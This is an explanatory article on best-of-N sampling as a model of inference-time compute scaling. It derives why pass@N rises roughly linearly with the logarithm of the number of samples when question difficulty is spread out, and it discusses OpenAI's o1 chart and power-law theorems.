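# Best-of-N sampling as a model of inference-time compute scaling: how success rates grow with samples when question difficulty varies

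## What is best-of-N sampling, and what is it meant to explain?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from an AI model without changing the model. A user or program asks the model the same question N times. The model answers from scratch each time, and a checking procedure picks one answer to submit. This takes roughly N times as much computation as a single answer, and on some kinds of question it raises the success rate a great deal. The method also serves as a simple mathematical model of how AI systems tend to score higher on tests when they can use more computation on each question.

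Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the training compute used to make the model. For several years AI companies improved their systems mainly by spending more on training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes a shift towards inference, and compares it to giving employees more time for each task instead of more years of schooling. Extra inference compute can make a single attempt longer (serial compute) or allow more independent attempts (parallel compute). Taken literally, best-of-N sampling adds only parallel compute.

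### Ten tries at one problem

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, normally drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. Two attempts at the same question can therefore end in different answers. A run (also called a "sample" in the literature) is one complete, independent attempt, and p is the probability that a run answers a given question correctly. The value of p depends on both the model and the question.

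Suppose someone asks a small model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 9,991. The answer is 97 and 103. Finding it takes some work, but checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. Suppose further that a single run gets it right one time in ten, so p = 0.1, and that the model makes ten runs. Each run fails with probability 0.9. Because the runs are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. In the remaining 65% of cases at least one of the ten answers is correct, and the multiplication will find it. The same reasoning gives the general formula:

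probability of at least one success in N runs = 1 - (1 - p)^N

The multiplication here serves as the verifier, which is any procedure that judges whether an answer is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a large study of repeated sampling, used two more practical kinds: unit tests, which run code to see whether it behaves as it should, and proof checkers, which check a formal mathematical proof line by line. A perfect verifier accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones.

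Simple arithmetic with the formula gives the following chances of at least one success.

| p | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | ≈100% | ≈100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | ≈100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The bottom row stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. A question with p = 0.001 is very unlikely to be solved in ten runs and almost certain to be solved in ten thousand. The turning point is near N = 1/p, which is also the average number of runs needed to get one success. When p is small, (1 - p)^N is very nearly e^(-pN), so the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product pN. It is about 10% at pN = 0.1, 63% at pN = 1, and over 99.99% at pN = 10.

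A question needs about 7.2 times as many runs to reach an 80% chance of success as it needs to reach 20%. This ratio, ln 0.2 / ln 0.8, doesn't depend on p, the chance that a single run succeeds. If we plot the number of runs N on a logarithmic axis, each question's chance of success therefore follows an S-shaped curve with a steep middle. A question with a tenth of the single-run success probability has practically the same curve, shifted right to ten times as many runs.

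Only a question with p exactly zero stays unsolved no matter how many times the model runs. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some non-zero probability would solve everything with unlimited runs. This is no practical help when p is one in a billion, because the runs would cost too much.

### One answer or many

The usual summary of results on a benchmark is pass@N, the share of its questions that at least one of N runs answers correctly. Brown and colleagues call this coverage. Its expected value is the average of the single-question formula over all the questions, each with its own p.

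Nobody can observe p directly, so pass@N has to come from counting. Brown and colleagues draw a large number of runs on each question, say T, and count the correct ones, C. They then work out what fraction of all possible groups of N runs, taken from those T, contains at least one correct run:

1 - (T - C choose N) / (T choose N)

If two of ten runs are correct, there are 252 ways to pick five runs. Of these, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 for that question is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The simpler method of putting the observed rate of 0.2 straight into the earlier formula gives 67%, and its estimates are too low on average.

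A high pass@N can mislead someone who plans to ask each question once, because their success rate is pass@1, the average of p over the questions. pass@100 counts a question as solved even if 99 of the 100 answers are wrong and the user can't tell which one is right. The success rate of best-of-N sampling equals pass@N only when the verifier is perfect; with any weaker way of choosing, pass@N is an upper bound.

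*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, reports o1's scores on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, with 15 problems per paper. With a single sample per problem, o1 averaged 74%. It scored 83% when OpenAI took 64 samples and submitted the most common answer, and 93% when OpenAI ranked 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function. Both methods can choose a wrong answer when a correct one is available, but they can only submit answers that some sample produced. So pass@64, the share of problems that at least one of 64 samples solves, must have been at least 83%, and pass@1,000 at least 93%.

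The programming results in the same announcement separate the two ideas more sharply. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. When the system picked its 50 from a larger pool with the help of test cases and a scoring function, it earned 213 points. Fifty submissions picked at random would have earned 156 on average. OpenAI then relaxed the rule to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection step altogether, and the score went to 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. In that last set-up the contest's own grader did the verifying. (Olympiad problems give partial points, so these totals are not pass@N in the strict sense.)

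### The o1 chart

A chart near the top of OpenAI's o1 announcement, dated 12 September 2024, made inference compute a popular subject. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The chart's two panels plot accuracy on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, with training compute on the left and test-time compute on the right. In the right-hand panel, the points rise in nearly a straight line.

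A straight line on such an axis means that accuracy = α + β × log10(compute), with α and β constant, so each tenfold increase in compute adds β percentage points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which appeared the next day, described accuracy as rising linearly while compute rises exponentially. ARC Prize, which runs a competition built on abstract visual puzzles, welcomed the chart as evidence that a test score now means little unless readers know how much compute produced it. But Forethought argues that the returns are poor, because each further point multiplies the compute needed by a constant factor, and that the logarithmic axis makes them look better than they are.

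The horizontal axis has no numbers, as Forethought also notes, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell from it how many words, seconds or dollars any dot represents. The chart shows only a rough trend, with accuracy rising from about 20% to about 80% while compute grows, by one reader's estimate, around a hundredfold.

The chart covers one model from 2024 on one contest, so it doesn't show how current systems perform. The general pattern has since appeared elsewhere. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model's success rate on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the compute budget for each task.

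OpenAI labels the chart's vertical axis pass@1 because the system submits one answer per problem. But a system could make many runs internally, check them and submit the best, and an outside observer would still call the result pass@1. A best-of-N account of the chart assumes something like this, with N standing for compute relative to a single run, though o1 may not work that way.

### Why a straight line is puzzling

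ARC Prize and Forethought both compared o1 with repeated sampling. ARC Prize cited an earlier entry by Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's worked examples. He scored 43%, and his accuracy also rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs. Forethought saw a similar trend in the curves of Brown and colleagues, which look straight between success rates of about 20% and 80% and form an S only over a wider range.

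Yet the single-question formula does not give a straight line when score is plotted against the logarithm of the number of runs. If every question on a test has p = 0.2 and the model has a perfect verifier, one run per question scores 20%, ten runs score 89%, and a hundred runs score almost 100%. A straight line from 20% to 80% over the same range would pass through 50% at ten runs. A perfect verifier is therefore not enough to produce logarithmic growth, although ARC Prize wrote that accuracy will grow logarithmically with compute so long as the search has an external verifier which contains the answer.

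One answer came from a reader of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *OpenAI o1*, had posted a brief notice of the release with links to OpenAI's pages, and the reader replied in the comments with a small model. It has 100 questions in order of difficulty, and the probability that one run solves question number i is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(a(i - i½)))

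Here i½ is the position in the ranking at which a run succeeds half the time. The steepness a determines how fast questions get harder along the ranking, with each question's odds of success equal to e^(-a) times those of the question before it. The commenter assumed a perfect verifier and fixed the score for a single run at 20 out of 100, so choosing a also determines i½.

With a = 0.1, for example, i½ is about 19. A single run then solves the easiest question 86% of the time. Question 50 has p = 0.043 and takes about 23 runs on average to solve, while question 100 takes about 3,300. Each question's S-curve is as steep as before, but the turning points are now spread over more than three orders of magnitude, so as N grows, a few questions at a time go from usually failed to usually solved, instead of all at once. The commenter found that the total score then rises roughly linearly with log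 N between 20 and 80 out of 100, and that o1's line resembled the curves for a between 0.05 and 0.1.

This is weak evidence about o1. The commenter did the calculation after seeing the chart, and judged the match from an axis without numbers. The steepness a was also free to vary, so the model could match almost any slope. The straightness of the line is more interesting, because it appears once questions differ enough in difficulty, without anyone building it in. The commenter claimed only that the scaling was similar, and thought that o1 was probably doing something at least a little more complicated than drawing independent runs.

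## How does a spread of difficulty produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis?

The LessWrong commenter presented the model as a list of assumptions and a set of curves, but gave no formula for how the score depends on N. A few lines of algebra give one, which shows why the score follows a straight line, what sets the line's slope and where it must end.

If h is the halfway rank i½, then p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(a(i - h))). With a = 0.1, the odds of success fall by about 10% per question, and the odds for the easiest of the 100 questions are about 20,000 times those for the hardest. With a = 0.05, the ratio is only about 140.

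When a is high, the test has a sharp cutoff. At a = 1, a single run almost always solves the first 15 questions and almost never solves any past question 26, so extra runs barely raise the score above 20 unless N is enormous. When a is low, the questions are similar in difficulty, so more runs can solve most of them. The word "steepness" can mislead, because a steep fall in p along the ranking makes the curve of score against N shallow.

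Psychologists use the same equation to score human tests. In item response theory, a test taker has an ability θ, a question has a difficulty z and a discrimination d, and the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(-d(θ - z))). Discrimination is how sharply a question separates weaker from stronger test takers. In the commenter's model, the difficulties are 1, 2, 3, ..., 100, every question has discrimination a, and the AI model has ability h. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) put this equation into the formula for pass@N, but they estimated the difficulties from data instead of spacing them evenly.

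### What one more run adds

Suppose a model has already made N runs on every question and now makes one more. The new run raises the score only on questions where it succeeds and all N earlier runs failed. If p_i is the chance that a single run solves question i, the expected gain on that question is p_i(1 - p_i)^N, and the expected total gain is the sum over all questions.

To find the sum, write q for the chance of failure, 1 - p, and treat rank as a continuous quantity x. On a logistic curve q rises along the ranking at the rate aq(1 - q), so a thin slice of the ranking of width dx corresponds to a change in q of dq = aq(1 - q)dx. The gain from that slice is therefore

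(1 - q)q^N dx = q^(N-1) dq / a

If the test has plenty of questions that are nearly certain at one end and nearly hopeless at the other, q runs from 0 to 1 and the integral is simple:

gain from run N + 1 = 1 / (aN)

The second run adds 1/a questions, the third adds 1/(2a), the fourth 1/(3a), and so on. The first run scores about h - ½, since its failures before rank h roughly cancel its successes after it. Adding everything up gives

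expected score after N runs ≈ h - ½ + H(N - 1)/a

where H(N - 1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(N - 1), with H(0) = 0. For large N it is very close to ln N + 0.58. The score is therefore a constant plus (ln N)/a, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3/a questions. The slope depends on a alone. A stronger model with a higher h gets a higher line with the same slope, as long as both lines stay away from the ends of the scale.

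The same slope can be derived from the turning points of the individual questions, which lie near N = 1/p. For a hard question, 1/p is roughly e^(a(i - h)), so the turning points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, with 2.3/a of them in every tenfold increase in N. The score rises by one question as N passes each turning point, and the S-curves of neighbouring questions overlap, which smooths the steps into a line. Other spreads of difficulty would space the turning points unevenly and produce differently shaped curves.

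### The luckiest of N draws

The formula can also be interpreted in terms of luck. Suppose each run draws a random ability, expressed as a position on the ranking, and solves every question up to that position and none beyond it. If the draws follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one) centred on h with scale 1/a, the chance that a draw lands beyond rank i is exactly p_i. With N draws and a perfect verifier, a question is solved if the highest draw reaches it, so the expected score is the expected maximum of the N draws, apart from the half question.

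The upper tail of the logistic distribution decays exponentially, so an ability that is a tenth as common is about 2.3/a ranks higher. With ten times as many draws, one is likely to be ten times as rare, which raises the highest draw by about 2.3/a ranks.

This picture gives the right average score but makes the score vary too much, because one lucky draw helps on every question at once. In the commenter's model, runs on different questions are independent, so good and bad luck mostly cancel. With a = 0.1, a single run per question gives a score of 20 with a standard deviation of about 3, whereas the imagined ability has a standard deviation of about 18 ranks.

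### Where the line bends

The scores below are the sums of the success probabilities over all 100 questions, calculated without the approximation. In each column, h is chosen so that one run scores 20.

| | a = 0.05 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway rank h | 11.7 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| p of the easiest question | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| p of the hardest question | 1 in 84 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 8 million |
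| Score at N = 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Score at N = 10 | 65 | 47 | 34 |
| Score at N = 100 | 97 | 70 | 46 |
| Score at N = 1,000 | 100 | 91 | 57 |

For a = 0.1, the rule of thumb gives a gain of 23 questions per tenfold increase in samples, and the gains in the table are 27, 23 and 21. The first gain is larger because H(9) is 2.8, while ln 10 is 2.3. Between scores of 20 and 80, the curve for a = 0.1 stays within about 2.4 questions of a straight line.

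The curve bends at the top because the questions run out. At any given N, the questions with a 20% to 80% chance of being solved span about 2/a ranks. For a = 0.1 and N = 1,000, they would span ranks 83 to 103, but there are only 100 questions. The straight-line formula includes the missing ranks, so at N = 10,000 it gives 116 questions solved, while the true expected score is 99.8. For a = 0.05, the span is twice as wide and the formula overshoots at a smaller N. At N = 100 it gives 115, while the true expected score is 97.

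The table shows no matching bend at the bottom because a single run already scores 20 on this test, which is above where the bend would appear. On a much harder test, where a single run solves almost nothing, the score would at first grow in proportion to N and only later follow the straight line.

### Fitting the o1 chart

The commenter estimates that the o1 chart gains about 60 points over two tenfold increases in compute, or 30 points per increase, which gives a = 2.3/30 ≈ 0.077. This is consistent with the full sum, which gives a score of 80 after a hundred runs when a = 0.08. Reaching 80 takes about 23 runs when a = 0.05 and about 280 when a = 0.1, so the commenter's range of 0.05 to 0.1 fairly describes the values that match the chart.

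Because a was free to vary, though, the model was almost certain to match the chart. If the unnumbered axis had covered a factor of 10, a steepness of about 0.026 would have fitted, and if it had covered a factor of 1,000, about 0.12 would have. The chart also doesn't show that the leftmost dot stands for a single run. The model could have been wrong only about the line being straight, and the chart can't test that precisely. The AIME has 15 problems, each worth almost 7 percentage points, so a curve that strays from the line by two or three points would be hard to tell from a straight one.

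The other results in OpenAI's announcement, from o1 at its maximal test-time compute, allow a slightly harder test of the best-of-N model. A single sample scored 74%. If we treat each such sample as one run and keep a = 0.08, 64 samples with a perfect verifier should solve practically every problem, but majority voting over 64 samples reached only 83%. Voting can discard a correct answer, so the gap doesn't refute the model's predictions of how often samples succeed. It does show that assuming a perfect verifier matters, even on a contest where every answer is a whole number.

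Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote the Forethought essay on logarithmic charts, also found o1 hard to distinguish from repeated sampling on such a chart. He guessed that o1 does better than brute force, because otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but he thought OpenAI's published data gave little evidence for this.

### Do real benchmarks have such a spread?

Measurements of other models can be used to check the value of a independently of the o1 chart. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates the intraclass correlation from published logs with up to 10,000 samples per problem. This is the variance of p across questions divided by s(1 - s), where s is the average of p. It equals 0 if every question has the same p, and 1 if the model always solves some questions and never solves the rest. The values range from about 0.4 to 0.6 across models and benchmarks.

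We can calculate the same quantity from the ranked-question model. When one run scores 20, the quantity is 0.22 for a steepness of a = 0.05, 0.46 for a = 0.1 and 0.69 for a = 0.2, so the measured range corresponds to a steepness between roughly 0.085 and 0.15. When one run scores 50, the measured range corresponds to a steepness of 0.06 to 0.10. Real benchmarks therefore seem to spread their questions as widely as the commenter supposed, to within a factor of two. None of this concerns o1 or the AIME, and we can't tell from a single number for the spread whether the questions are evenly spaced.

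Truong and colleagues tested the logistic equation on 12 language models and 120 questions from four benchmarks, with up to 2,500 samples per question. In each trial, they estimated the questions' difficulty from eight of the models. They then estimated the ability of each of the other four models from only 50 samples per question and used it to predict that model's whole pass@N curve. As a baseline, they put the success rates observed in those 50 samples directly into the pass@N formula. Over 100 random splits of the models, the logistic equation's predictions were closer to the true curves for nearly every pairing of model and benchmark. One likely reason is that the direct method assigns p = 0 to a question with no success in 50 samples, and so predicts that the model will never solve it, whereas the logistic equation gives it a small positive p.

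Truong and colleagues also estimated a model's ability from easier questions alone and used it to predict the curve on harder ones, including from the 2024 AIME to the 2025 AIME. The errors were consistently low. Their main version gives every question the same discrimination, as the commenter's model does. This is decent support for the logistic form over the range they studied, but weaker support at very large N, where the curve depends on questions with extremely low success rates, which they removed. They call their evidence on repeated sampling preliminary.

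The spread also differs between benchmarks. In a separate analysis of multiple-choice tests in the same work, the estimated difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 0.55 on ARC Challenge (science questions). These figures describe the probability that small models assign to the right option, so they don't translate into values of a for free-form answers, but the difference between them suggests that no single steepness will suit every test.

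### What the logarithmic axis hides

Run N + 1 adds only 1/(aN) solved questions, so the number of samples needed to solve each further question grows in proportion to the number of runs already made. With a = 0.1, one more run on all 100 questions adds about one solved question at N = 10, a tenth of a question at N = 100 and less than a hundredth at N = 1,000. Each additional solved question therefore takes about 100, 1,000 and 13,000 samples respectively. A system with a perfect verifier could stop sampling a question once it has a correct answer, which cuts these figures to about 53, 310 and 1,240, though they still rise quickly.

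On the chart this looks like steady progress. The Forethought essay contrasts the chart with ones like that of Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential growth. Ord describes exponentially rising cost as a typical sign of brute force, though he adds that refined methods sometimes show it too. In another analysis, he found the same pattern in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, whose score on hard mathematics problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) it wrote.

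The compressed distances on the axis can be very large in practice. ARC Prize needed 70 hours to run o1 on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o got through in 30 minutes. That is a factor of 140, or a little over two tenfold steps. When OpenAI presented o1's successor, o3, on the same family of puzzles, the high-compute version used more than 1,000 times the compute of the cheapest o1 setting. Ord put its cost at about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. In April of that year Ord (2025) reported that the estimate for the low-compute version had gone up from $20 to $200 per task, and he presumed that the high-compute version had gone from $3,000 to $30,000. A tenfold error in cost is only one step sideways on such a chart. (These are launch-era estimates and no guide to what the same performance costs later.)

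Logarithmic returns can still produce steady progress if prices fall exponentially. The Forethought essay estimates that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the compute cost of a given result by about a factor of four each year, though it cautions that the historical rate for training may not carry over to inference. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy four times as many runs after a year. In the ranked-question model, this adds 1.4/a solved questions a year, or 14 at a = 0.1. In a February 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord grants that the gains are steady but says that the exponential growth in inputs behind them can't continue forever.

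*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a reply to Ord on the Alignment Forum, argues that the axis should show cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task, rather than absolute cost. A system that spends more only because it now completes larger tasks is no less competitive with human labour. For this to explain the rising cost in the ranked-question model, human effort per question would also have to grow by a factor of e^a from each rank to the next, or tenfold every 23 questions at a = 0.1. That seems unlikely within a single exam, but quite possible on a benchmark that mixes five-minute jobs with projects lasting weeks.

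The value of a solved question may vary as well. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* accepts that logarithmic returns probably limit everyday use. It also says there may be thresholds, where a $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query can't, but expresses uncertainty about whether the world works that way. At a = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in runs adds about 69 ranks, if the ranking extends that far. A percentage score gives the last of those questions the same weight as the first.

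## Which spreads of difficulty give which curves?

The straight line in the ranked-question model comes from one particular spread of difficulty, with equal steps in log-odds from each question to the next. For any other spread, pass@N follows from a more general formula:

pass@N = 1 - average of (1 - p)^N over all questions

Let p be the chance that one run solves a given question. The failure rate after N runs is the average of (1 − p)^N over the questions, so it depends on how p varies as well as on its mean. Suppose a single run scores 10% on a test. If every question has p = 0.1, ten runs score 65%. If the model always solves one question in ten and never solves the rest, ten runs still score 10%. Every other test with the same single-run score falls between these two. For a given single-run score, more runs help most when all the questions are equally hard, and any spread of difficulty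 reduces the benefit.

### Reading difficulty from the slope

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of log-difficulty, ln(1/p). Plotted against ln N, each question's S-curve is steepest near the question's log-difficulty, so after N runs the model has solved most of the questions with log-difficulty below ln N and few of those above it. A graph of pass@N against ln N is therefore roughly the cumulative distribution of log-difficulty.

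It is a smoothed version because luck also affects how many runs it takes to solve a question. For small p, the logarithm of the number of runs up to the first success is the log-difficulty plus a random term with a standard deviation of about 1.3. This term has the same distribution for every question, so the smoothing is the same on every test.

When the success rate is plotted against ln N, the slope at N is approximately the average of Np × e^(-Np) over the questions, where p is the chance of solving a question in one run. A question contributes most to the slope when p = 1/N, and more than half that maximum when p is between about 0.23/N and 2.7/N. The curve is steep where many questions fall in that range and flat where few do. If half the questions had p = 0.5 and half had p = 0.0001, the score would reach 50% by ten runs, only 55% after a thousand, and 82% after ten thousand. Repeated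 sampling alone therefore does not produce any particular law of growth.

### Five spreads

The table gives pass@N in per cent for five distributions of p, calculated from the averaging formula.

| N | Log-difficulty spread evenly | Beta(0.3, 3) | Bell-shaped log-odds | p uniform from 0 to 0.2 | p uniform from 0.02 to 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 32 | 37 | 25 | 58 | 61 |
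| 100 | 56 | 67 | 58 | 95 | 99.2 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 83 | 87 | 99.5 | ≈100 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 99.95 | ≈100 |

In the first column, log-difficulty is spread evenly between p = 1 and p = 1/10,000. The density of p is then proportional to 1/p. If p_max and p_min are the ends of the range, the middle of the curve is a straight line:

pass@N ≈ (ln N + 0.58 + ln p_max) / ln(p_max / p_min)

The range here covers four factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in N adds about 25 percentage points. The ranked-question model is nearly the same, because for hard questions the log-odds of success almost exactly equal the negative of the log-difficulty.

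*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the curves for several distributions, including this one, for which the share of unsolved questions eventually shrinks like (1 - p_min)^N / N, which is close to exponential. This is compatible with the straight line because the line holds only while N is well below 1/p_min. Beyond that point, only the questions at the hard end of the range remain unsolved.

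The second column uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(b-1) × (1 - p)^(c-1), where b governs how thickly questions crowd near p = 0 and c how quickly they thin out towards p = 1. The unsolved share after N runs is

c/(b+c) × (c+1)/(b+c+1) × ... × (c+N-1)/(b+c+N-1)

Each factor is the chance that the next run fails on a question that all earlier runs failed on. For large N, the product approaches a constant times N^(-b), which is a power law. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes the same Beta assumption to model how pass@N grows.

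With b = 0.3 and c = 3, the first factor is 3/3.3, so one run leaves 90.9% of the questions unsolved. Ten runs leave 62.7%, a hundred leave 33.4% and a thousand leave 16.9%. The limiting power law, 1.34 × N^(-0.3), gives 67.2% for ten runs, 33.7% for a hundred and 16.9% for a thousand. It fails at N = 1, where it gives 134%, but is very accurate from a hundred runs on. From there, each tenfold increase in N almost exactly halves the unsolved share, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

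This halving is much slower than the exponential decline on any single question because the easy questions tend to be solved first, leaving the harder ones. On average, a run solves 9.1% of all questions, but only 2.3% of those still unsolved after ten runs, 0.29% of those unsolved after a hundred and 0.03% of those unsolved after a thousand. Half the questions in this distribution have p above 2.7%, but 10% have p below about 1 in 8,000, and 1% have p below about 1 in 18 million.

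In the third column the log-odds follow a normal distribution. The median question has odds of 1 to 100, and one standard deviation changes the odds by a factor of ten. Most turning points then lie near the middle of the range, and the total score forms an S-curve, shallower than that of a single question. If μ is the average log-odds against success and s the standard deviation, a good approximation is

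pass@N ≈ Φ((ln N - μ + 0.58) / √(s² + 1.64))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under the square root, s² comes from the spread of difficulty and 1.64 from luck. The upper end differs from the Beta case. Going from 100 to 1,000 runs divides the unsolved share by 3, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 divides it by 6. The factor keeps growing, so the failures fall faster than any power law.

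The last two columns have the same pass@1 and similar scores at N = 10, but only one allows questions with p arbitrarily close to zero. If p is uniform from 0 to 0.2, the unsolved share is close to 5/N, a power law with b = 1. If no question has p below 0.02, the unsolved share is at most 0.98^N and eventually falls exponentially. At N = 1,000, about 1 question in 200 is unsolved in the first case and about 1 in 100 billion in the second.

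A test may also contain questions that the model can never solve. If a share A of the questions has p above zero, the curve becomes

pass@N = A × (1 - average of (1 - p)^N over the solvable questions)

If some questions are impossible, adding runs takes the score towards A, the share of questions that can be solved, instead of 100%. With 20% impossible questions, every entry in the table would be 0.8 times as large.

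### When failures follow a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues proved two theorems that identify exactly which of these distributions give a power law. According to the first, if the density of p near zero behaves like K × p^(b-1), with K and b positive constants, then for large N

1 - pass@N ≈ K × Γ(b) × N^(-b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The second theorem is the converse. If the failures fall like N^(-b), then the density near zero must behave like p^(b-1), provided that it is reasonably regular there.

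The proof of the first theorem starts from the unsolved share, which is the integral of (1 - p)^N times the density of p. When N is large, (1 - p)^N is negligible unless p is at most a few times 1/N. For such small p it is almost equal to e^(-Np), so we can use that instead, and we can replace the density by K × p^(b-1). Substituting u = Np then moves N outside the integral:

∫ K p^(b-1) e^(-Np) dp = K × N^(-b) × ∫ u^(b-1) e^(-u) du

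The remaining integral is the definition of Γ(b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies how to allocate a fixed sampling budget, uses the same substitution. The argument doesn't depend on the density at larger p, so two tests can have the same exponent b even if they have very different numbers of easy questions.

The converse relies on the same cut-off. After N runs, the unsolved questions are mostly those with p below about 1/N, so if the unsolved share falls like N^(-b), the share of questions with p below 1/N must fall at the same rate. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that no block of questions has p exactly 0 and that the density does not oscillate wildly. A theorem by Jovan Karamata gives the result for the cumulative share without the second assumption.

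If the density falls to zero faster than any power of p as p approaches 0, the failure rate also falls faster than any power of N. For a density that vanishes like e^(-v/p), with v positive, we can estimate the failure rate by finding the p that contributes most to the integral. Its main factor is e^(-2√(vN)), which falls faster than a power law in N but slower than an exponential.

The straight line is the limiting case in which b goes to zero. When failures follow N^(-b), each tenfold increase in N brings 10^(-b) times the gain of the one before. This ratio is a tenth for b = 1, about half for b = 0.3, and about 89% for b = 0.05. Over two or three tenfold steps, the curve for b = 0.05 is hard to tell from a straight line. At b = 0 all the gains are equal, and the density p^(b-1) becomes 1/p, which spreads log-difficulty evenly.

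But a density of 1/p cannot extend to p = 0, because its integral would be infinite. A perfectly straight line therefore requires a lower limit on p above zero, whereas a power law with b above zero can in principle continue forever.

Both theorems describe questions drawn from a distribution, while a real benchmark has a fixed list. On any such list, the hardest solvable question eventually makes the decline exponential. With 100 questions drawn from the uniform distribution between 0 and 0.2, the hardest typically has p of around 0.002, so the power law breaks down after several hundred runs. With 100 questions drawn from Beta(0.3, 3), it breaks down after tens of millions of runs, which few experiments would reach.

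The choice of vertical axis can also mislead. Researchers often plot -ln(pass@N) instead of the unsolved share, but the two are nearly equal only when pass@N is close to 1. For Beta(0.3, 3), -ln(pass@N) falls with an exponent of 0.39 between N = 1 and N = 10, 0.38 between 10 and 100, 0.34 between 100 and 1,000, and 0.32 between 1,000 and 10,000. Someone who stopped at 100 samples would find an almost perfect power law with the wrong exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate b by fitting a distribution to the questions' success rates, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also addresses prediction from limited samples.

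### Working backwards from a curve

So far we have started with a distribution and calculated a curve. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, also worked in the opposite direction. His model is a system that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, with a different failure probability for each question. He assumed that these failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution and that the verifier is perfect. In the notation used here, where p is the chance of success, his formula is

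pass@N = A × (1 - Γ(b+c) Γ(c+N) / (Γ(c) Γ(b+c+N)))

The ratio of gamma functions is a compact form of the product from the Beta example, and A is the ceiling. Levi fitted the formula to curves that Brown and colleagues had measured on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. For three small models, the fitted b was between 0.32 and 0.38 and the ceiling was between 0.93 and 1. He took the small values of b as a sign that most questions were hard for these models.

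A Beta distribution is convenient, but the method does not depend on it. Levi's procedure for recovering the distribution has three steps:

1. Measure pass@N over a wide range of N and estimate the ceiling A.
2. Calculate (A - pass@N) / A, the share of solvable questions that are still unsolved after N runs.
3. Apply an inverse Laplace transform to this function of N.

The third step works because (1 - p)^N equals e^(-σN), with σ = -ln(1 - p). The unsolved share is then an average of decaying exponentials, and the inverse transform gives the weight of each decay rate σ. For hard questions, σ is almost equal to p. Levi suggests that developers could use the result to choose training questions that are difficult but still solvable.

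The full curve determines the distribution of p in theory, but small errors in the measured curve can produce large errors in the recovered distribution. The smoothing described earlier also hides fine detail, so two groups of questions whose p differs by a factor of three or four merge into a single rise.

A curve measured up to some largest N gives very little information about questions with p far below 1/N. Suppose 10% of the questions have p equal to one in a million. After a thousand runs, the score is only 0.01 percentage points higher than it would be if those questions were impossible. So even when the fitted ceiling A is below 1, there may be no strictly impossible questions, in which case 1 - A is the fraction of questions that are almost never solved within the measured range.

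Levi also offers a rival explanation that involves no spread of difficulty. Every question has the same failure probability, but each new run is more redundant than the last, so that N runs are worth only

1 + 2^(-κ) + 3^(-κ) + ... + N^(-κ)

independent ones. The parameter κ sets how quickly the runs become redundant. In one of his fits a single run fails 95% of the time and κ is 0.62, which makes 10,000 runs worth about 85 independent ones. This version also matches the measured curves well at large N. A curve of pass@N alone therefore can't show that questions differ in difficulty.

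The rival explanation is hard to defend for best-of-N sampling because the runs are independent by construction. Comparing success rates on individual questions is a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted these rates and found that they varied widely, with many close to zero.

They also report that the failure rate on each question falls exponentially with more runs, as it would if the runs were independent. This is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because their estimator, which Brown and colleagues also used, counts correct runs but ignores their order. It would give a nearly exponential curve for each question even if later runs tended to repeat earlier ones.

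### Why would benchmarks have such spreads?

The theorems explain the shape of the curve by the spread of question difficulty, but they don't explain why questions have that spread. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the distribution of success rates would follow a power law near zero. One is that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty while avoiding questions that are too easy or too hard. The other is a selection effect, in which researchers give more attention to a striking pattern such as a power law than to an irregular curve.

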